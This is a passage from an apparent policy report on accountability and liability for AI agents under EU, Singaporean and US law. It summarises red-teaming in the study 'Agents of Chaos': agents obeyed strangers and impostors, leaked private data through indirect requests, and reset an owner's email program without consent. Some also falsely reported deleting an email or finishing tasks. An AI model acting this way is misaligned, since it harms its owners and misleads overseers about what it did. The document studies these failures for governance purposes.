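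It is fair for the firm to have duties here, because it made the decision. But it lacks the knowledge to fulfil them, so the July 2026 amendments now require the original vendor to give the new provider technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". Authorities will be able to fine a vendor that doesn't comply.

However, the vendor owes none of this help if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the vendor's terms could therefore leave the firm with all of a provider's duties but without the vendor's information. The exception has some justification, because a vendor that gave a clear warning should not have to help a customer who ignored it. It is harder to defend when the vendor advertises its agent as able to do anything and rules out high-risk uses in the small print.

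The Commission published draft guidelines on such disclaimers in May 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that, under the draft, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. If those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable, a bare disclaimer would not exempt the system, and the vendor would have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start. This would close much of the loophole if the final guidelines keep it.

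### How well does the Act fit agents?

The Act has no separate category for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* quotes a published answer in which the Commission says the existing rules cover agents, because an agent contains at least one general-purpose model and will usually also be an AI system. The amending regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes describing the technologies a certification body is qualified to assess.

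The first difficulty is deciding whether an agent is high-risk. Providers decide this themselves based on the agent's intended purpose, which is often unclear for a tool that can do many things. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a study in which experts could not classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. An agent that trains employees on the job, for example, might or might not count as vocational education.

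High-risk systems must also be suitably accurate, and their providers must declare how accurate they are. An accuracy figure works well for software that checks X-rays for tumours, because each scan either shows one or does not, but it is less useful for an agent with an open-ended job. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees liked, but it also sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices but then lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the *Wall Street Journal*, which the newspaper could not have predicted from a single accuracy figure.

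The paper's most serious criticism is that human oversight under Article 14 depends on people being able to follow what a system is doing and to stop or reverse it. Agents may act too quickly for anyone to follow, and some of their actions are permanent, so stopping an agent after it has erased a customer's records may be too late to help the customer.

This is a fair description of many agents, but it need not be a fault in the law. One could also read Article 14 as a limit on design. On that reading, if nobody can reverse a deletion, the vendor should make deletions recoverable or have the agent ask first. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that this would make agents slower and more expensive. Some companies would find an agent with proper oversight no longer worth having.

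Under the Act's amended rules, the Commission's AI Office supervises developers. It also generally supervises an agent if the same corporate group made both the agent and its model, while national authorities supervise most other agents. If the logistics firm's vendor built its agent on another company's model, the two companies would answer to different regulators about the same mistake, and each regulator would hear only part of the explanation.

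### Singapore's division of work inside the firm

The AI Act mostly treats a deployer as a single party. IMDA's framework looks inside it. The current version, 1.5, dates from May 2026, with an update in June, and draws on comments from more than 60 companies. It suggests dividing the work among four groups:

- Leaders decide what the firm will use agents for, which data the agents may see, and how staff should escalate problems.
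- Product teams design the agent or set it up, test it before release, monitor it afterwards and teach people how to use it.
- Security teams set minimum protections and regularly attack the system themselves to find its weaknesses.
- Users attend training, follow the firm's policies and report faults promptly.

Users have modest duties, and the firm has duties to them in return. IMDA wants firms to tell users what an agent can do, what data it can reach and what the users are responsible for. Workday, which makes software for personnel departments, gives its staff factsheets that list what each agent can do, such as summarising an applicant's profile, and what it can't, such as deciding whom to hire. IMDA also recommends that staff keep practising the work that agents have taken over, so that they can still do it when an agent breaks down.

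IMDA's example of dividing responsibility is a system of three agents that the Singapore office of PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, built to draft the research sections of internal reports. A user chooses the sections, and the agents, working mostly one after another, find material and write a draft from PwC's templates. Four parties share responsibility for the system. The "use case owner" confirms that the firm has a good reason to use it and remains accountable for its responsible use, including enough human oversight. The technology risk team advises on security, access rights and regulation. An internal team called the AI Factory builds and maintains the system. Subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

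The specialist is the last person to see a draft but is not responsible for every error in it. The specialist should catch any wrong figure that reading the source would reveal. If the figures went wrong because the developer released a new version of the model, the AI Factory should have noticed, because PwC assigned it to watch for such changes so that users would not have to. If the specialists never had time to read the sources, the use case owner is responsible.

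However, PwC had an easy case. It built the system itself, so it had fewer outside suppliers to argue with. Its reviewers are subject experts, and a bad draft does no harm until somebody uses it. The description is also PwC's own and includes no evidence about how well the arrangement works. PwC updates the templates as regulations and markets change, but the description does not make clear which of the four parties does this, a small gap like the one that caught the two-year customer.

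The logistics firm could copy the idea for its deletion agent. A named manager would answer for the decision to let an agent delete records at all. The product team would answer for the approval screen and the backups, and the security team for the agent's access to the database. The employee would answer for reading the request and reporting anything odd.

### How contracts move the risk

Contracts can undo a careful division of duties. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that, in the United States, software companies have in some settings made end users manage risk, which works badly when those users have little practical control. The terms of service that *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* examined openly do this by treating whatever an agent does as the user's own action.

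Instructions for use can have the same effect less visibly. The vendor of the hiring agent might write, "A qualified person must review every ranking." Article 14 allows the vendor to leave some safeguards to the deployer, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the instructions, so the logistics firm copies the sentence into its staff handbook. Although each step looks responsible, the task has passed from the vendor, which could have made the rankings easier to check, to a recruiter, who can only accept or reject them. The vendor would still have a regulatory duty to design the system well, whatever its customers had signed, but it could point to the sentence in a dispute.

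Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that sells another firm's high-risk system under its own name becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties by default. The company and the original maker can agree by contract that the maker, which knows the system better, will keep those duties.

For high-risk systems, Article 25 will also require a written agreement between the provider and the suppliers of its models, tools and components, setting out what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not. If the hiring agent reached the firm's files through a free, open-source connector, the connector's maker would not need such an agreement with the vendor. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which could help small companies that cannot afford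 to negotiate their own.

IMDA gives deployers similar advice. They should settle in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and ask suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data. They should also ask for technical features such as access keys limited to what the agent needs and records of which tools it used. If the supplier refuses, the deployer can choose another product, build its own or give the agent less to do. Giving the agent less to do is probably the most useful option for a small firm with no bargaining power, because the firm can, for example, remove the agent's permission to delete without the vendor's consent.

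The contract between the firm and its vendor does not bind people who did not sign it, such as the driver whom the agent wrongly ranked last. Who compensates such people is a separate question.

### Where the principle gives no clear answer

The principle that duty should follow knowledge and control settles many ordinary cases. It divides duties among the companies and people behind an agent roughly as set out below. Some of these duties are already law somewhere or soon will be, while others, such as the developer's duty to warn vendors before it changes a model, are at most good practice.

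| Party | What it controls | What it is likely to know | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, testing and release | How the model tends to fail | Test the model with tools attached; disclose its faults; warn vendors before changing it |
| System provider | The agent's tools, default settings and approval screen | How the agent behaves in tests | Make actions understandable and, where possible, reversible; pass on known faults |
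| Maker of a connector or other tool | Which commands the tool accepts | That a command arrived, but seldom why | Document what the tool permits; block what it promised to block |
| Deployer's leaders | Whether to use an agent, for what, and with how many reviewers | What a mistake would cost the firm and its customers | Limit the agent's uses; give reviewers time and authority |
| Deployer's product and security teams | Permissions, backups and monitoring | How the agent behaves on the firm's own data | Test before release; restrict access; watch for changes |
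| Reviewer | Whether to approve, edit or reject | What the screen shows, plus their own expertise | Read the request; refuse what they cannot understand; report faults |

If a vendor has to disclose only the faults it knows about, it can shorten the list by testing less, so a duty to disclose needs to come with a duty to investigate. The code of practice includes such a duty for the gravest dangers of the most capable models, but the duty to investigate everyday mistakes is much looser. Even for high-risk systems, the relevant technical standard describes how to measure accuracy but doesn't set a minimum acceptable level, according to *Regulating AI Agents*.

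Sometimes two parties are equally able to prevent a loss. The vendor could have made deletions recoverable, and the logistics firm could have kept a backup. The vendor can do this more cheaply, because it can build an undo function once for all its customers, whereas each customer would have to arrange its own backup. But if the law put the duty on the vendor alone, firms might stop keeping backups and lose their data if the undo function failed. When a loss would be permanent, it is probably worth paying for both.

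The hardest case is one in which nobody has the knowledge. Suppose the logistics firm connects its hiring agent to a scheduling agent from a second vendor, and the scheduling agent treats a low ranking as a withdrawn application. Neither vendor knew about the other, and the firm, which had control because it connected the agents, may employ nobody who could have tested the combination. Making the firm responsible would give it a reason to hire a tester or leave the agents unconnected. A large bank can afford a tester, but a haulage company with 30 employees probably can't and would have to keep the agents separate. Whether small firms should have to forgo agents they cannot test is a political question that the principle does not settle.

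## Can an agent's action be traced to the people behind it?

Dividing duties in advance achieves little if nobody can find out afterwards who did what. Suppose the customer who pays every two years phones the logistics firm to ask where its records have gone. The database log shows that a user called "ops-admin" deleted them at 14:02, but three agents and five employees share that account. A manager who wants an explanation doesn't know whom to ask, so accountability in Bovens's sense cannot begin.

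A useful record has to show which agent acted, on whose behalf, and under what permission. It also needs the version of the model, because a new release may explain why an agent that had worked well for months went wrong. If somebody approved the action, the record should include what their screen showed at the time, because without that nobody can later tell whether the reviewer was careless or was misled by what the screen showed.

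Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call such a record "decision–action lineage". The record runs from the source data to the effects of the action, with a separate entry each time one agent hands work to another. For the two-year customer, the entry between the first two agents would have shown "no invoice for a year" going in and "inactive" coming out.

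The record of an agent's actions should come, where possible, from the software that carried them out, because the agent's own account can be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent reported that it had deleted a confidential email that was still in the mailbox. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents have an advantage over human employees here, since engineers can design them to record their activity automatically.

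### A delegated action, step by step

Much of the necessary technology already exists. A standard called OAuth 2.0 lets people give an app limited access to their account on another service, for example so that a calendar app can read their bookings on an airline's website. OpenID Connect, which extends OAuth, lets a website confirm who someone is through an account they hold elsewhere, for example with Google. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes extending both standards to agents.

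Their proposal uses three tokens, which are small digital credentials that other software can check. One identifies the person and another identifies the agent. The third, the delegation token, specifies what the person allows the agent to do and for how long. The person signs this token digitally, which makes it hard to forge. It refers to the other two tokens, which ties the permission to one person and one agent.

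At the logistics firm, a deletion might then go like this:

1. An operations manager signs in and allows the agent to propose deletions from the customer database until Friday.
2. The agent receives its own credential instead of borrowing the manager's password.
3. The agent asks the database connector for a list of old accounts. The connector checks the agent's credential and the delegation token, confirms that the permission covers the request, and returns the list.
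4. The agent starts a second agent to search the billing system for open orders. The second agent gets its own credential and a narrower permission, which lets it read billing records for an hour but change nothing.
5. The first agent sends an approval request. An employee approves it, and the software stores the employee's name, the time and a copy of the screen.
6. The connector deletes the record and logs the command, the credential and the result.

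*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes the identifiers and logs that such a system needs. An identifier could come with an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's tools, and the people and companies behind it. Tool providers could refuse agents that lack one, giving vendors a reason to supply it. Chan and colleagues want both the company that runs the agent and the companies that provide its tools to keep logs. The vendor's log would show how the agent came to request a deletion, and the connector's log would show what happened to the database. Any discrepancy between the two could help an investigator decide where to start.

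The manager's permission in the first step is hard to write well. "Tidy up old customers", for example, leaves the model to decide too much. South and colleagues recommend precise rules about which files and databases the agent may use, because ordinary software can enforce these even if someone tricks the model. The manager could write the permission in plain English, have a model translate it into rules, and check the result, though South and colleagues admit that people will miss some translation errors, especially in long policies.

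Singapore's IMDA similarly recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify, and that a central register list every agent with its permissions. The record should distinguish what an agent does independently from what it does for a particular user. As a rule of thumb, a person should not be able to give an agent more access than they have.

IMDA also wants each agent's identity tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Only the link to a human user is sufficient by itself. A department needs someone whose job is to explain an action such as a deletion, and naming a supervising agent leaves open who supervises that agent.

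### Where the chain breaks

The simplest way to lose the link between an action and a person is to use a shared account, such as "ops-admin". A related problem arises when several people share one agent. IMDA notes that current systems for checking identity are typically designed for a single individual, so they don't work well for an agent whose users have different permissions. If a payroll clerk and a driver share an assistant, it might show the driver salaries that only the clerk may see, and the log might not show which of them asked.

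The chain also breaks when agents pass on authority without limits. Suppose the first agent gives all its permissions to a second, which gives them to a third. The third agent can then delete records, although it only needs to read invoices, and the log may name only the manager who signed at the start. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, discusses this problem as "recursive delegation", along with agents that act for several users. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops the OpenID Connect standard. It separates the tools available for today's agents from longer-term problems such as delegated authority.

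IMDA says permissions should not be transferable by default, so the second agent would need its own. The earlier proposal for delegation tokens adds a way to specify that permission. The second agent replies to a request by stating exactly what access it will use, such as "read-only, two columns of the 2025 transactions", and either the user or the first agent approves. If the first agent approves, no person has checked the access, but an investigator can at least see what the agents agreed.

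Permissions should also expire. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* sometimes turned a short request into a background process with no end, reported success and moved on. An expiry date would limit what a forgotten process could access, though it would not stop every such process.

Finally, the logistics firm may have no right to see the fullest record, which the vendor has because it runs the agent. Or the vendor may have kept no log, since many business customers don't want a supplier to store their data, and some suppliers offer to keep no logs as a privacy feature. In 2024, Chan and colleagues reported that Google's version of this offer kept logs for 72 hours. Those logs would be gone if a customer complained a month later. The firm would do better to settle in the contract which logs the vendor keeps, for how long, and who may see them.

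### Whom do agents obey?

A delegation token shows who was entitled to instruct the agent, but the agent may follow someone else's instructions. For *Agents of Chaos*, a research team set up agents that ran on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5. Each had an owner, a long-term memory, an email account, access to a group chat and almost unrestricted use of its own virtual computer. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

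The agents did most of what strangers asked, provided the request did not look harmful. One gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. Another refused a direct request for private information but disclosed it when asked indirectly. An agent also recognised an impostor in one conversation, then accepted the same impostor as its owner in a new one and obeyed instructions to delete its own files.

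*Agents of Chaos* attributes this to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a consistent representation of whom the agent serves, whom its actions affect and what it owes each of them. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful. Better engineering could fix some of this, but a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text, so it cannot reliably tell which carries authority.

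That is a good reason to check authority in the software around the model. A database connector can reject any command without a valid token, however persuasive the stranger was. But tokens don't help if a stranger talks the agent into misusing a permission it has. The log would then show a valid permission from the manager for something the manager never wanted, so it also has to record whose message prompted the action.

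The study does not show how often agents fail in these ways, because the researchers were looking for individual examples and used early software with few restrictions. Some of their attempts to make agents misbehave also failed. One agent refused to forge the sender of an email, and another warned a fellow agent about a researcher's suspicious requests. However, the agents shared bad information as readily as good. One agent, without being asked, gave another a set of rules that an outsider could edit. If the second agent had caused harm by following those rules, its log would have identified the first agent as their source, but the first agent's owner might not have known about them.

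### When agents belong to different organisations

An agent's action is easiest to trace when one organisation controls every agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues distinguish three situations. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls all the agents, as the logistics firm does with its three database agents. Under "federated governance", several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In "open environments", agents interact on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

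Suppose the logistics firm's agent books lorries from other companies. If the firm ran all the agents involved, it could order any team to hand over its logs. On a freight marketplace, it could see another company's logs only if the marketplace's rules allowed it. On the open internet, the firm might not even know who ran the agent that accepted the booking, however complete its own records were. Reid and colleagues argue that at each stage the deployer has less control, and more depends on shared frameworks and public infrastructure.

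Payment companies have started to build some of this infrastructure. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, while a Visa protocol lets merchants confirm an agent's identity. The paper's own design would check agents and employees against the same company record of who may approve what, and set aside part of a spending limit before each payment. Suppose an agent may spend $10,000 a day and two copies of it each try to spend $8,000 at the same moment. Each payment is within the limit by itself, but the second would fail because the system would already have set aside $8,000 for the first.

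Common standards are still at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes research on agent security and identity. It invited comments until April on a concept paper about identity and authorisation, and planned meetings on barriers to using AI in particular sectors. In its reply to a NIST request for information, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between what people expect of agents and what companies have implemented.

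NIST has since published two blog posts on agent identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) explains why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in late October with design principles. Neither is a standard that a customer could write into a contract. Also in October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) listed collecting and retaining evidence among ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, but deployers may use them too.

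### Privacy, cost and the surveillance of staff

A detailed log of agents' actions also records what people do. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about the person, and that governments or companies could abuse it. At the logistics firm, the approval log would show how quickly each employee worked and how often they made mistakes. A manager could use it to rank staff or push them to approve requests faster, which would make the checking worse.

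One reply is to collect detail in proportion to risk. The firm might keep the full record of each deletion but only a daily count of the searches. It can also limit who sees the records. Chan and colleagues suggest giving most people only summary statistics, and releasing names when someone shows a compelling need or an independent adjudicator agrees. Summaries alone would protect the employees but could not show who approved a particular deletion, so it seems better to keep the names and restrict access to them until something goes wrong. Because the firm might break its own rule, some propose a data trust, in which representatives of the users decide who may see the data.

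Employees may also need the log to defend themselves. If the firm blames someone for approving the deletion, a copy of the screen could prove that it showed only a line of code.

Systems for checking identity raise a privacy problem, because an OpenID provider, such as Google, could track a person's agents from one service to the next. South and colleagues acknowledge this and discuss credentials that would let an agent prove only the facts a service needs, without going through a central provider each time. These credentials are less widely supported and would take more work to introduce.

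Cost is a reasonable objection to recording everything, since someone has to store the logs and know how to read them. Repeated sign-ins also slow people down. But logs kept only briefly may be gone by the time they are needed. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems would not cover the firm's database agent. Even if it did, six months would be too short, because a customer who pays every two years may not notice the deletion until the next invoice is due. Keeping the deletion records for three years would probably cost little, because deletions are a small part of what the agent does.

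### What a log cannot settle

*Agents of Chaos* draws on an unusually full record, including the complete group chat. The record shows that one researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with that researcher's approval it reset its owner's email program instead. The owner had not agreed to this and had to set the program up again.

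Nobody disputes these facts, but *Agents of Chaos* leaves open who was at fault. It might be the person who made the request, or the owner, who had not set up access controls. It might also be the makers of the agent software, who had allowed it to run almost any command, or the model's developer, who had trained a model that gave in to pressure. Assigning fault requires a judgment about what each of them should have done, which the log does not provide.

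Logs also record events, but many failures of responsibility are omissions, such as an undo function that the vendor never built or a test that the firm never ran. An investigator would have to look for those in design documents, budgets and emails between managers. The log will, however, contain the employee's click, with a name and a time. It may even show that the employee spent only thirty seconds on the request, but it won't show who decided that one person should check 960 deletions a day.

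## Who pays when an agent causes harm?

A good log records that the agent proposed the deletion, an employee approved it and the connector carried it out, but the customer has still lost $100,000. The customer cannot recover the money from the agent, which owns nothing and is not a legal person, so it has to show that a company or a human is liable. It might sue for negligence, argue that an employer is liable for its staff, claim under a contract, or argue that the agent was a defective product. Lawyers developed these claims with people and ordinary goods in mind, and none of them fits an agent perfectly.

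### Negligence

Negligence is harming someone else by failing to take reasonable care. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a claimant in the United States generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the harm would not have happened without the breach and was closely enough connected to it, and that there was a loss.

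The customer has a reasonable case against the logistics firm. A firm that holds a customer's records should look after them, and a careful firm would not let an agent delete them without a backup. A backup would have prevented the loss, which was a foreseeable result of not having one. The case against the vendor is harder, partly because many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties with no contract.

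The main difficulty in assigning liability for harm caused by an agent is deciding what was foreseeable. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes current law as depending on how much the user controlled an AI system's output and how well the developer could foresee its uses and harms. When an agent chooses its own steps, the user has less control and the developer can foresee less. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that if an agent misbehaves rarely and at random, its user may have had no reason to think it dangerous.

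*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a good case that an agent's unpredictability doesn't excuse the firm that deployed it, because it is part of the risk the firm accepted. In law, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, which resembles Thompson's point about foreseeing blunders. Published reports already describe agents that exceeded their instructions and did things nobody could undo, so a deployer ought to know that this can happen. The argument is weaker for a kind of harm that no agent has caused before.

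Even a strong negligence claim can be expensive to prove. An expert has to say what a reasonable firm would have done, but firms have little established practice for supervising agents. The firm and the vendor also hold most of the evidence.

### An employer's liability for its staff

Under vicarious liability, even a careful employer must pay for its employees' wrongs. The claimant must show that the wrongdoer was an employee, did something wrongful, and did it as part of the job. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* discusses the American definition of an employee as someone whose employer has the right to control "the manner and means" of the work.

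The logistics firm can instruct its AI agent and switch it off, but it is not liable for the agent as it would be for an employee, because software has no legal duties and so cannot commit a legal wrong. The firm can be liable for a wrong committed by the employee who clicked "approve". If that employee carelessly approved the deletion of an account marked "active", the firm must pay, and the customer need not show that any manager did anything wrong. If the screen showed only a line of code, the employee may have behaved reasonably, and the customer then has to show that the firm itself was negligent.

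This gives a lawyer seeking damages from the firm a reason to prove that the employee was careless, even if the real problem was the approval screen.

Some legal scholars would extend the rule to AI by analogy, so that a firm would pay for its agent's mistakes as it pays for a clerk's. A firm then couldn't escape liability by replacing clerks with software. However, courts judge a clerk against what a careful clerk would have done, and there is no agreed equivalent for an agent. An agent may make fewer mistakes than a clerk overall but make some that no clerk would.

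### Contract

The customer's best claim is probably under its contract with the logistics firm. The customer has to show that the firm made a promise, broke it and thereby caused a loss. If the firm promised to keep the records for as long as the agreement lasted, it broke that promise whether a clerk, an agent or a burst pipe destroyed them, so the customer doesn't have to explain how the agent works.

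Contracts can limit how much the firm recovers from its vendor. Suppose the vendor's terms limit its liability to one year's fees, or $12,000. The firm might pay the customer $100,000 and recover only $12,000, even if the vendor's confusing screen was the main cause of the harm. Such limits tend to reflect bargaining power rather than fault.

Agents can also make contracts, or seem to. When Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine, it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. If a firm's sales agent offered such discounts, the firm might have to honour them, because a buyer can often rely on an offer that reasonably appears to have the firm's authority. A buyer who talks an agent into selling a lorry for a dollar would have a much weaker claim, since no reasonable buyer would believe the firm had agreed to it.

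### Defective products

Product liability could suit harm caused by agents because the claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that this advantage is limited, at least in the United States, where only manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that left the factory cracked, bring truly strict liability (liability that does not depend on fault). A claim over a bad design or warning comes close to requiring proof of negligence, because the claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the maker should have given a better warning.

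Nearly all complaints about software concern its design or its warnings, because every copy is the same. The customer could easily describe a better design for the deletion agent, one with an undo function. It would be much harder to show that picking the wrong record made the model defective, since every available model sometimes makes mistakes. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product.

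*Acting with AI* would apply product law where an agent works as a bounded tool and a defect in that tool causes the harm. It would use other rules where the harm grew out of a long series of choices that a person and an agent made together. The deletion agent seems close to a tool, but an agent that manages a firm's accounts for a year is not.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software that customers use as an online service among the products covered. The makers of a defective component and of the finished product can both be liable, so a victim may be able to sue the developer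 of an agent's model.

Suppose that one of the firm's drivers buys a personal agent to sort family photographs. It deletes them, and a data recovery company charges €2,000 to get them back. The driver does not have to show that anyone was careless, and the new rules make the rest easier to prove. The law firm Covington (2025) describes several ways in which a court may presume part of the case:

- If the damage results from an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use, the court may presume a defect. Deleting photographs that the driver asked the agent to sort would probably qualify.
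- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court may presume that the defect caused it.
- If the case is too technically difficult to prove even after the company has disclosed its evidence, the driver may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The law firm Reed Smith adds in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that courts can order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form, which is useful when the evidence is an agent's log. The firm says a court may also presume a defect if the company withholds evidence or has broken mandatory safety rules. A breach of the AI Act's duties might therefore help a claimant here too. The vendor cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability to a consumer. It is also responsible for defects that arise after the sale while the product remains under its control,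 for instance because it failed to supply a security update.

None of this helps the customer who lost $100,000, because the Directive covers damage to "natural persons" (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*) and the customer is a company. Even for individuals, the Directive excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. The driver whom the hiring agent ranked last cannot use it either, because it does not cover discrimination by itself. The new rules are a large improvement for people whom an agent injures or whose private property it damages, but many agents work in offices, where their mistakes mostly cause financial loss.

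The Directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries have been slow to pass them. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted the progress of the 27 member states:

| Progress by August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
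| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were then expecting to adopt their laws in the autumn. If a country misses the deadline, consumers there generally cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

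National laws will also differ on a defence that could matter a great deal for AI. Makers can normally escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. Germany is keeping this defence, but Finland is not. If an agent deleted photographs because of a tendency in its model that no known test could reveal, a Finnish owner might receive compensation while a German owner received nothing.

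In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault easier to prove. It would have let courts sometimes presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a European business that loses money through somebody else's agent depends on its contracts and its country's ordinary negligence law.

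### California and the excuse that the AI did it

Since January 2026, California law has ruled out the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. The statute, AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers the developer, the vendor and the logistics firm.

The section still lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. In a California court, the logistics firm could not argue that it isn't responsible because the agent decided to delete the records, but it could argue that the records were corrupted before the deletion, that nobody could have expected this kind of failure, or that the vendor's screen was misleading.

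Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*. How powerful it is depends on how often the excuse would otherwise have worked, and a company can still make the similar argument that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. The section creates no new duty of care, and the customer still has to prove its case. The section's main benefit may be to make defendants argue about what people did, such as whether they tested the agent or kept a backup.

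### Dividing the $100,000

Suppose the customer sues both companies and the court allows both claims. A jury finds the logistics firm 50% at fault for running the agent without a backup, the vendor 30% at fault for its approval screen, and the customer 20% at fault for ignoring two emails about whether its account was still in use.

Comparative negligence reduces the customer's compensation in proportion to its own fault. The customer can recover $50,000 from the firm and $30,000 from the vendor, for a total of $80,000.

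If the vendor is insolvent, the customer gets $50,000 under several liability, because each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full $80,000 from the firm. The firm may then claim $30,000 from the vendor, but will probably recover little of it. American states use both rules and various compromises between them, which Nguyen and colleagues describe.

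| Rule | Customer receives if both can pay | Customer receives if the vendor is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant at least 51% at fault | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Contributory negligence, which bars any claimant who was partly at fault | $0 | $0 |

A small change in the percentages can greatly change how much the firm pays. Under the third rule, if the jury had found the firm 51% at fault and the vendor 29%, the customer would have received $80,000 from the firm instead of $50,000.

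If the vendor is insolvent and either the firm or the customer has to bear the loss, the firm seems the better choice. It chose the vendor and could have asked whether the vendor was insured, while the customer may never have heard of the vendor. The EU's Directive also generally lets a victim recover the whole amount from any company liable for the damage. Making the firm pay for the vendor's mistakes is unfair in extreme cases, though, because a rich company that was 1% at fault could end up paying for nearly everything.

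The agent is assigned no percentage of the fault because it cannot pay, but jurors may still blame it. To study what happens to that blame, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases involving generative AI, including one about lost data. At first, participants could divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again.

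In between 27% and 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is calculated, some of the AI's blame moved to the victim or the user rather than the deployer. If jurors moved ten percentage points of blame from the agent to the customer in the deleted-records case, the customer would lose $10,000. Real juries may behave differently, because the participants read short descriptions online and did not discuss the cases with one another.

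Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. If the user blamed for the harm could not pay, the victim could then recover full damages from another liable party. The rule would not protect a victim who is blamed for the harm.

A 2026 Colorado law divides fault for some discrimination claims between the developers and deployers of automated systems, according to how much each contributed. It applies when a system has materially influenced an important decision, such as whom to hire.

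### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about a company's responsibility for its AI came from a dispute over a small airline refund. In 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give such discounts after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

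Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the site more than another. In February 2024 it found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

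Blycha and colleagues cite the decision as an example of a deployer's responsibility for an automated system. The decision is a modest precedent because the tribunal handles small claims and does not bind other courts. The chatbot also gave information that a person then acted on, whereas an agent might have bought the ticket itself. Since Air Canada was the only defendant, the tribunal did not have to decide what share of the liability a software supplier should bear.

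### Mobley v. Workday

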